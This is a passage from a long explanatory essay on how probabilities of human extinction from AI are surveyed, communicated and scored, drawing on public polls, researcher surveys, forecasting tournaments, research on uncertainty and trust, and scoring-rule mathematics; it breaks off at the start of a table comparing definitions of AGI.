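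In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". This time the median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

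The first of those estimates fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by 600,000. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to an expected 160 million deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government might make AI its top priority if it relied on the first survey, but if it relied on the follow-up, it would do more good by making a few road junctions safer.

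The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so these results don't show which change lowered the estimates.

| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5% | Not tested |
| Examples of probabilities | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Either the "1 in X" format or the examples could have lowered the estimates. People mostly see percentages for events that have a reasonable chance of happening, such as rain or an election win, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because those numbers feel small. People use "1 in X" to talk about lotteries, where X is often in the millions. The examples may also have acted as anchors, numbers that pull later estimates towards them. Both medians are slightly lower than the odds of a newborn becoming president, so people may have compared extinction with that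 example and judged it less likely.

Testing the two empty cells would help separate the explanations. One group could see that the chance of dying from lightning is about 0.0003% and then answer with a percentage, while another answered in odds without seeing any examples. Researchers could also try odds with more ordinary examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If answers then rose to about 1 in 50, the examples would be the main cause.

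Most respondents probably had no particular probability in mind before the survey and came up with one that suited the format, so 1 in 15 million shouldn't be treated as what people really think once they understand small numbers. Justifying an estimate that low would take strong reasons to rule out nearly every route to extinction this century. A list of unlikely events doesn't provide those reasons, and the respondents had no better grounds for 5%.

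The median for AI, however, stayed similar relative to the median for all causes, at 40% of it in the first survey and 50% in the follow-up. This comparison is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but it suggests that people may have steadier views about how AI compares with other dangers than about the size of any of them. For the same reason, the order of the predictions in Yahoo/YouGov's grid may be more informative than the percentages.

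*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) explains why estimates of very small probabilities are unstable. People usually treat such probabilities as zero, but give an unlikely event too much weight once they are asked about it. A survey can therefore create some of the worry it reports. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they were accurate in simulated worlds where the right answer was known. It was also testing comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike.

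A reader of that post, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking people for a rough range first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down. He also suspected that people are more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about events that improbable. If he is right, surveys that ask for percentages will tend to overstate the public's estimate of extinction risk.

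Someone who already has a number in mind should be less influenced by how the question is asked. Evan Hubinger, for instance, would presumably have said "more than 1 in 10" if asked for odds. But many AI researchers have probably never worked out a p(doom), and their answers could depend on the question almost as much as the public's do.

### What did AI researchers say in 2023?

The most cited figures on researchers' views come from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which 2,778 researchers answered. Researchers got different versions of the question about extinction. One was almost the same as the Harvard question, but without the assumption that development would go largely unimpeded, and researchers could give any number. According to Kestin and Soares, the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

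Another version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. These medians are inconsistent for the group as a whole, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. YouGov found the same pattern with nuclear weapons, where naming a particular cause produced a higher answer than asking about all causes together. A third version set a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5%. The limit apparently did little to lower estimates, perhaps because most of those who expected a catastrophe expected it within a century.

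Even a single version can support very different headlines. Suppose nine researchers give these invented answers: 1%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the real survey. All of these sentences are true of them:

- The typical researcher gives a 5% chance.
- On average, researchers give a 16% chance.
- More than four in ten researchers give at least a 10% chance.
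- Most researchers give a 5% chance or less.

In the real survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question. The claim that "half of researchers give at least a 10% chance" is based on the top of that range. It is fair for the version about losing control, as long as readers remember that the other half gave less. Shortening it to "researchers say 10%" is misleading because that sounds like an agreed estimate. Only one of the nine researchers said 10%, and the others ranged from 1% to 80%. Shortening it further to "there is a 10% chance" also omits that the figure came from researchers' answers.

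"Half of researchers" also means half of those who replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports two criticisms of the surveys by AI Impacts, Grace's organisation: that too few people had answered earlier rounds to represent the field, and that the organisers had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. The team also tried to get more researchers to take part in 2023.

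Even a large number of replies can mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. If a quarter of all researchers would give at least 10%, and they are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey about AI's future, they would make up 40% of the respondents. The error could also go the other way. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to think its dangers are manageable, and that the most worried may have left the field or never joined it.

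The median at the Harvard event was 50%, ten times the 5% in the researchers' survey. The audience had chosen to attend, picked their answers from bands, and assumed that nobody would obstruct the companies. The event also took place more than two years after the survey, and in that time AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Given these differences, the higher median doesn't mean that the audience knew something the researchers had missed. The 2023 survey records what researchers thought before these developments, so an article that cites it as what "researchers say" also wrongly presents those views as current.

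## Should a warning about AI carry a probability?

The week after Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, the software engineer Jake Gold asked people at AI companies to stop publishing such figures. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that AI poses serious risks and that warning the public about them is reasonable. He objects to the number because he thinks it makes people believe in expertise and evidence that nobody has.

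Other critics object that these warnings spread fear, that governments rely on the figures, or that one figure covers several different outcomes. Someone could accept any one of these objections and reject the others.

### Expertise and evidence

Gold argues that when an "alignment science lead" says 10%, most non-technical people assume they are hearing an expert estimate. During the pandemic, epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to compare and populations to study. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold also points out that Hubinger only finished college in 2019, but this is a weaker argument, since more years in computing wouldn't have given him practice at forecasting extinctions.

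Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten, answers much of this question. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. The die and the new machine both had a 10% chance, even though the speaker knows much more about the die. Ordinary words work the same way. The answer is "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, but dozens of good studies support the first answer, while the second rests on nobody ever having had a reason to suspect a link. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask separately.

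Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This is harder to defend, because that person could just as well divide the future into three outcomes (AI destroys the world, AI rules it, AI does neither) and give each a third. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a 2024 podcast episode, disputes all five of his arguments, including this use of 50%. Alexander's case for publishing estimates doesn't depend on the 50% figure, though, because he thinks everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

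Alexander has a good account of what a probability means, but Gold is probably right about how people interpret one. People tend to assume that a number comes from measurement or calculation, and the reader of a headline can't ask Hubinger how he got his. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but some of the coverage left that out. This seems to me a better reason to add a few words than to remove the number. Someone who writes "My guess is about 10%, and nobody knows how to calculate it" isn't claiming to have a special method.

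Leaving out the number also has a drawback. Alexander gives the example of a team that calls it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy. The first might happen if everything went right, while the second would need new physics. Listeners who get only the words have to supply their own numbers, which vary widely. The experiments with laptop batteries showed that the numbers people supply for a word like "possible" can be far too high. Nobody has tested whether people hear "AI could kill everyone" in a similar way, but if they do, the warning without a number that Gold recommends could cause more alarm than Hubinger's 10% did.

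Bryan Cantrill, another software engineer, worries more about the alarm itself. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Cantrill recalls that his own mistakes as a young man caused needless panic among less technical people. He concludes that experts hold the public's trust and mustn't abuse it. Jacob Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would work, and he is not an expert on infrastructure, weapons or extinction.

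A step-by-step account checked by a biologist would meet this objection. Deleting the 10% would not, because the mention of a bioweapon would still frighten people. Cantrill's demand is fair for each step of the account, but too strict as a rule about who may speak, since hardly anyone is an expert in every field that such a danger involves.

### Too unreliable for governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against using these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom owes the public an explanation, especially when the restriction harms some groups more than others. For instance,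 a ban on releasing AI models openly would hurt the companies and users who benefit from open models.

They then look for something that could justify a figure. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and they don't think that animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are similar enough to help. Theory can sometimes stand in for past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can work out roughly how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

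Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't tell us whether to trust their estimates for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second.

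That number is so large partly because the two forecasters are predicting different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both scores in nearly the same way, and by my calculation about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. That is far more than anyone has made about catastrophes, so the conclusion still holds.

Even so, a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a figure. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, and its costs would be as bad as 10 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the measure would save 8 million lives on average if the initial chance of extinction were 1%, and 80 million if it were 10%.

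| Chance of extinction without the measure | Average number of lives saved | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 720 million | Yes |
| 30% | 240 million | Yes |
| 10% | 80 million | Yes |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | No |

The measure breaks even at a probability of 1.25%. A government that decides by expected loss and rejects the measure is acting as if the probability were lower, even if no official has said so.

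Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments shouldn't go by expected loss when the probability has no proper basis. They prefer policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the danger. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter when it was called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be so sure of that if the risk could turn out to be high as well as low. Englander wanted the policies to be helpful on balance if the risk is high, too.

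They answer this kind of challenge by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a political principle, and no evidence about AI could settle it. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering billions of people without their consent will put the burden on the companies instead.

The essay also mentions that Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone a techno-optimist, and they take the story as a sign that numbers communicate badly. I think it shows the opposite. If Khan had only said that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned that she put the chance of disaster at about one in seven.

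Their conclusion is also milder than their title. They ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each figure, so that policymakers can judge whether it is good enough to act on. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, and they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies.

### One figure for several outcomes

Some people who take the danger very seriously also dislike p(doom). Speakers mean different outcomes by "doom", and the number makes this harder to notice. Unlike "I'm worried about AI", which is obviously vague, "My p(doom) is 40%" sounds exact, so two people can discuss it for an hour without realising that they mean different things.

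Critics also find a single p(doom) figure fatalistic, because it sounds like a weather forecast even though people can still change the outcome. A reader of the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor made a related point by comparing AI with asteroids. We can estimate how often large asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect them, and use that estimate to decide how much effort to put into deflection. AI has no such baseline, because it would not exist without human effort, and companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of making a product. A p(doom) therefore has to assume some amount of safety work, and people who give one rarely say how much.

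A longer sentence mostly solves both problems. "If companies carry on as they are now, I think there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050" states the outcome, the date and the condition. Perhaps people don't say it because it's too long to be a catchphrase.

The host of *Doom Debates*, an online interview show, defends giving even a rough probability. The host would agree that arguing over 30% or 70% was a waste of time if everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%, but more than a third of the show's guests don't accept that range. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and the host thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy.

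People who put the chance at 30% and 90% would both support the invented measure in the table, so they have little reason to argue about which of them is right. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would oppose it, even if they agreed with the other two about everything else. A very rough number is enough to tell supporters from opponents.

People's policy views might shape their probabilities, though, rather than the other way around. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles, and a low one could just as easily show commitment to free markets. In that case, you could still tell from the numbers who disagrees with whom, but persuading someone to revise their number wouldn't affect how they vote.

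### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An AI researcher might accept all this and still hesitate to say, "My guess is 10%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%." Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

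The results below pool the four experiments. Each is the difference from the group that saw no uncertainty, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| | Range of numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

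A range slightly reduced trust in the figure and hardly affected trust in its producers. The statement in words reduced both more. The fourth experiment used statistics on migration, a much more divisive subject in Britain, but people's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. In a later field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, some saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

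A larger follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), had mostly similar results. It surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. All of them read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a general statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the general statement lowered trust in the people who produced the figure, by 0.12 points.

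The second study by Kerr and colleagues is closer to the AI case because it included a forecast. Among 2,309 people in the UK, some read an estimate of current daily deaths and others read a projection of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 had no clear effect on trust in the projection or its producers. A general statement of uncertainty again reduced trust in the number, by 0.25 standard deviations across both timeframes, but did not reduce trust in the source.

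Kerr and colleagues cite another, less reassuring pandemic study, in which people who saw a range for future deaths reported less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older research in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Neither study by Kerr and colleagues found that candour about uncertainty increased trust.

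For a warning about AI, these results favour "2% to 30%" over "there is a lot of uncertainty". But all the ranges came from official data or scientific models. An AI researcher's range usually comes from the same personal judgement as the estimate itself, and nobody knows whether people would be as forgiving of such a range.

Van der Bles and colleagues, in their second experiment, made some of the ranges half as wide and others twice as wide, and participants found the figures about equally uncertain. A listener may therefore react to "2% to 30%" much as they would to "9% to 11%". The speaker would keep the listener's trust, but the listener would have missed how weak the grounds for the figure are. Some loss of trust in the figure would suggest that the listener had understood this.

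### False alarms

Trust matters partly because people who lose it may ignore the next warning. LeClerc (2014) recounts in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that in 2008 officials told people on the US Gulf Coast they faced "certain death" if they stayed for Hurricane Ike, and 40% of residents still disobeyed the order to leave. Anyone who stayed and survived learned that the officials' certainty was misplaced.

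In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had University of Washington students decide each day whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the overnight temperature and advice on whether to salt. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze was worse. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the 354 students trusted and followed the advice more when it came with the probability of a freeze. False alarms made students only moderately less likely to follow the advice.

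An independent experiment helps to explain why a probability might protect a warning's credibility. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play a game of 100 rounds. In each round, a player could pay a fee or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version the fee was 75 tokens. The chance of a loss averaged 50%, so a player who knew nothing more would do best by always taking the risk. Paying was worthwhile only in rounds when the chance exceeded 75%. Players were shown the chance for each round, advice ("take the risk" or "take the cost"), both or neither.

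Plain advice worked better than a probability when the right choice was to carry on as usual. The probability worked better when players needed to do something different, because those who had followed plain advice that turned out wrong became less willing to follow it again. Giving players both captured most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up, Bolton and Katok explained to players how they had worked out the advice, but found little evidence that this could replace the probability.

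This matters for AI because people who warn about extinction are asking the world to stop what it is doing. If someone hears "we must pause AI" and then sees nothing terrible happen, they may decide that the speaker was wrong. They have less reason to if the warning was "we must pause AI, because there is a 10% chance that it kills us", since a 10% danger usually doesn't happen. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* makes a similar point about volcano alerts, which people become less willing to obey mainly if they take them for yes-or-no predictions.

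*The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024), a newer study, complicates this. Its two experiments compared an ordinary tornado warning, a shape on a map, with versions that also gave the chance of a tornado. People understood the danger better and trusted the warning more when they saw probabilities. But when the warning area included everywhere with at least a 10% chance, they made fewer correct decisions about taking shelter where the chance was low and more where it was high, and the two effects cancelled out. Probabilities improved decisions overall only when the warning area started at a chance of about 30%.

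Many estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are near 10% or lower. Tornado probabilities in that range discouraged people from taking shelter when they should have. A warning without a number might therefore prompt more action than an honest estimate of 10%, at least the first time. That is a reason to omit the number only if the speaker wants to prompt action rather than let people decide for themselves.

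The experiments on false alarms also had students salt roads or risk tokens many times and learn after each decision whether they had been right. Deciding whether to build superintelligence will not offer that kind of repeated feedback. The results apply better to smaller warnings that can be proved wrong within a year or two, such as a forecast that AI will enable a major cyberattack.

### Conviction and certainty

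Nate Soares thinks people who worry about AI are far too timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and treat the idea as shameful, but are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker presents it as obvious. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that it could start within three years.

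His other evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Soares acknowledges some of this filtering, but a bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody showed similar people a gentler book.

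The same problem affects Soares's account of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares concluded that the bill was already too mild, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a new industry. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

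*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. The best themes were jobs and children. The team argues that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Coxon's post, published ten months after the study, attracted enormous attention, but that doesn't show that it mobilised people. The study compared themes, not levels of conviction, so a blunt warning about extinction could still do better than a timid one.

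Some people who share Soares's worries fear that his approach will backfire. They say that a near-certain prediction of doom sounds crazy to most people and may make them dismiss a simpler argument, that experts disagree too much for anyone to be sure superintelligence is safe. They also think that treating a disputed claim as obvious makes listeners feel stupid for doubting it. And someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and worries that a badly managed halt would make things worse can't honestly join in saying "this is ridiculous and should stop". Others reply that urgent political action is very hard to get if every message about the danger is hedged.

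Soares accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. He uses "cowardice" to mean hiding what you believe, not having a modest tone. He thinks people who are unsure whether the danger is 25% or 90% get so absorbed in that question that they sound unsure about everything and forget their firm belief that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

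He has a point about those people. If someone is sure that the chance of extinction is either 25% or 90%, they are sure that it is at least 25%. They can say "I'm certain that this is far too dangerous" without exaggerating, even though they don't know which figure is right. They would be exaggerating only if they called extinction itself certain.

It's different for someone who, like the engineer with the new machine, gives equal weight to a model that puts the risk at 1% and one that puts it at 19%. Their estimate is 10%, but they think the real danger is as likely to be tiny as large. They can be fully convinced that a 10% chance of extinction is worth a great deal of effort to prevent, but they can't honestly claim to be convinced that the danger is large. If they sound convinced of that, they will mislead people about the strength of their grounds.

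The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents extinction as certain once somebody builds superintelligence. That is candid coming from Yudkowsky, who puts the probability above 95%. If Hubinger used the same words to mean "more than 10%", he would be claiming much more than he believes.

Soares also dislikes the phrase "extreme risks" because it lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny at one time and large at another. This is a good argument for giving a number, since someone who has said 10% can still change their mind but will have to admit it.

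## How do forecasters separate an event's size from its chance?

Organisers of forecasting tournaments specify the size of an event in the question, so forecasters estimate only its likelihood. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They all estimated the chance of this same outcome, however much they worried about extinction.

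The organisers first fix the event's size, then a date, a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, and any conditions. Forecasters give a probability only after these are set.

### Turning "disaster" into a question

Nobody can score a forecast that "AI will be a disaster", because people will disagree about whether a disaster has occurred. The tournament used two thresholds. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and it counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction, so that a few hundred survivors would not leave the outcome in dispute.

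Thresholds exclude some severe outcomes. An AI disaster that killed 700 million people would not count as a catastrophe, because the threshold is 10% of humanity, or about 800 million. Someone who expects AI to permanently take control but leave people alive could honestly answer "almost zero" to both questions, though many people would include that outcome in their p(doom).

Deaths can at least be counted, but experts disagree about what qualifies as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task that people can do. The tournament therefore asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The rule is clear, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's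 judgment as well as progress in AI.

The rule for settling a forecast can also change what its number means. *Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed experts and superforecasters since 2025. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose "rapid" AI progress as the scenario closest to reality. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A reader pointed out that someone 99% sure that 30% of the panel would pick a scenario and someone only 51% sure of it would both write "30%". Likewise, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording to describe the 23% as a predicted share of panelists.

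### Asking about more than one size

Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the roughly 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters who answered.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
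| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Two AI experts with the same views may give different probabilities, such as 12% and 3%, because they define the event differently. A reader who doesn't know both definitions would think the expert who said 12% was more worried.

Which danger looks greater also depends on the size of the event. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). If we can treat the medians as one person's views, that person gives an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and a nuclear one less than 2%. One argument forecasters gave against extinction was that millions of people live in remote places and AI would have little reason to kill them. This argument gives little reason to doubt that AI could kill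 a tenth of humanity.

The same method works for claims that are neither hopeful nor gloomy. In spring 2026 the panel spread its probabilities over the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of matching electricity by 2040, a 24% chance of matching agriculture and an 11% chance of matching the rise of humans. An earlier round of the survey had put the Industrial Revolution in the same class as agriculture. Adding the chances for that class and the one above it gives transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2040. A journalist could make the same forecast sound bolder by reporting a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, or duller by reporting only the 11%.

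The conditions a forecast assumes need the same care as the size of the event. A follow-up survey asked 78 superforecasters to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, and their median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. In the tournament, the same people had given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. Hadshar reports this as a more than fourfold increase, which makes sense if they had given a low number partly because they didn't expect AGI. But the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, didn't name AI as the cause, and superforecasters in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. Some of the increase, perhaps a lot of it, may therefore come from the change in the question.

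Precise questions didn't produce agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters had not moved each other much after four months of discussion, even with rewards for persuasive arguments. They agreed more about priorities, and both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among the dangers. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that wasn't yet spending anything on these dangers.

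The probability levels themselves are unreliable. The public's answers fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question format changed. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that nobody knows how best to ask for very low probabilities.

### Why the honest number scores best

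A well-written question is no use if forecasters have a reason to exaggerate. Tournaments deal with this through the scoring rule, and the most common one is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster reports a probability r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster's real belief is p. The penalty they should expect is

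p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the forecaster's belief, p, so the choice of report, r, doesn't affect it. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true belief. Someone who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

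Raising the stakes does not move the lowest point from r = p. If the organisers multiplied every penalty by a million because the question was about extinction, the whole expression would become a million times larger without changing where it is lowest.

It's different if they raise the penalty on one side only. Some scholars think they should, because underestimating a threat to humanity is a much worse mistake than overestimating it. Suppose a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The expected penalty becomes

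9p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

For someone who believes 10%, both terms now have the same weight, since 9 × 0.1 and 0.9 are equal. The best report is therefore halfway between 0 and 1, which is 50%. For any other belief, setting the slope to zero gives 18p(1 − r) = 2(1 − p)r, and so

r = 9p / (1 + 8p).

Under this rule, a superforecaster who believed that extinction from AI had a 0.38% chance should report 3.3%, slightly more than the AI experts' median of 3%. There's no sign that the experts inflated their answers this way, but a nine-to-one penalty could produce the whole gap between the groups even if they agreed about AI.

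Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue against such penalties. They want forecasters to give unbiased numbers and policymakers to add caution when they decide what to do. If policymakers ignore any danger below 1%, Karger and colleagues would rather educate them than push the forecasts above 1%. This seems right, because a government that received a forecast inflated from 10% to 50% could not recover the original number, and might add its own safety margin on top.

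### Rare events barely affect the score

The Brier score rewards honesty, but only very slightly when probabilities are small. Suppose an event really has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected extra penalty is (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081. (The version of the score that Karger and colleagues use doubles this.) Saying 40% about an event with a 50% chance adds an expected penalty over 120 times as large, although most people would call that a much smaller mistake than being wrong by a factor of ten.

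The logarithmic score penalizes the two mistakes more similarly. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Forecasters again minimize their expected penalty by reporting honestly, but a mistake raises it by a different amount.

| True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
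| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |

The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, whereas the worst possible Brier penalty is 1, which the forecaster can make up for on other questions. Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks partly for this reason.

No scoring formula can make up for how seldom rare events happen, though. If 100 unrelated dangers each have a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time beats one who correctly said 1%, under either score. Human extinction provides even less evidence for comparing forecasters because it is a single event.

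For dates after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to try hard to find the true answer, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same. The organisers can also score the forecasts within days. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this method can reward people for sharing a mistake.

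The top fifth of AI experts at predicting other people's forecasts gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. That top fifth was only five people, so the difference is weak evidence that better forecasters are less worried. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

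### "Minimal AGI" by 2028, AGI in 2050

Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The experts in the spring 2026 panel survey gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Legg and the experts were answering different questions, though he sounds far more confident than they do that AGI is close. Legg's definition and test below come from the same interview.

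| | Legg's "Minimal AGI" | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|
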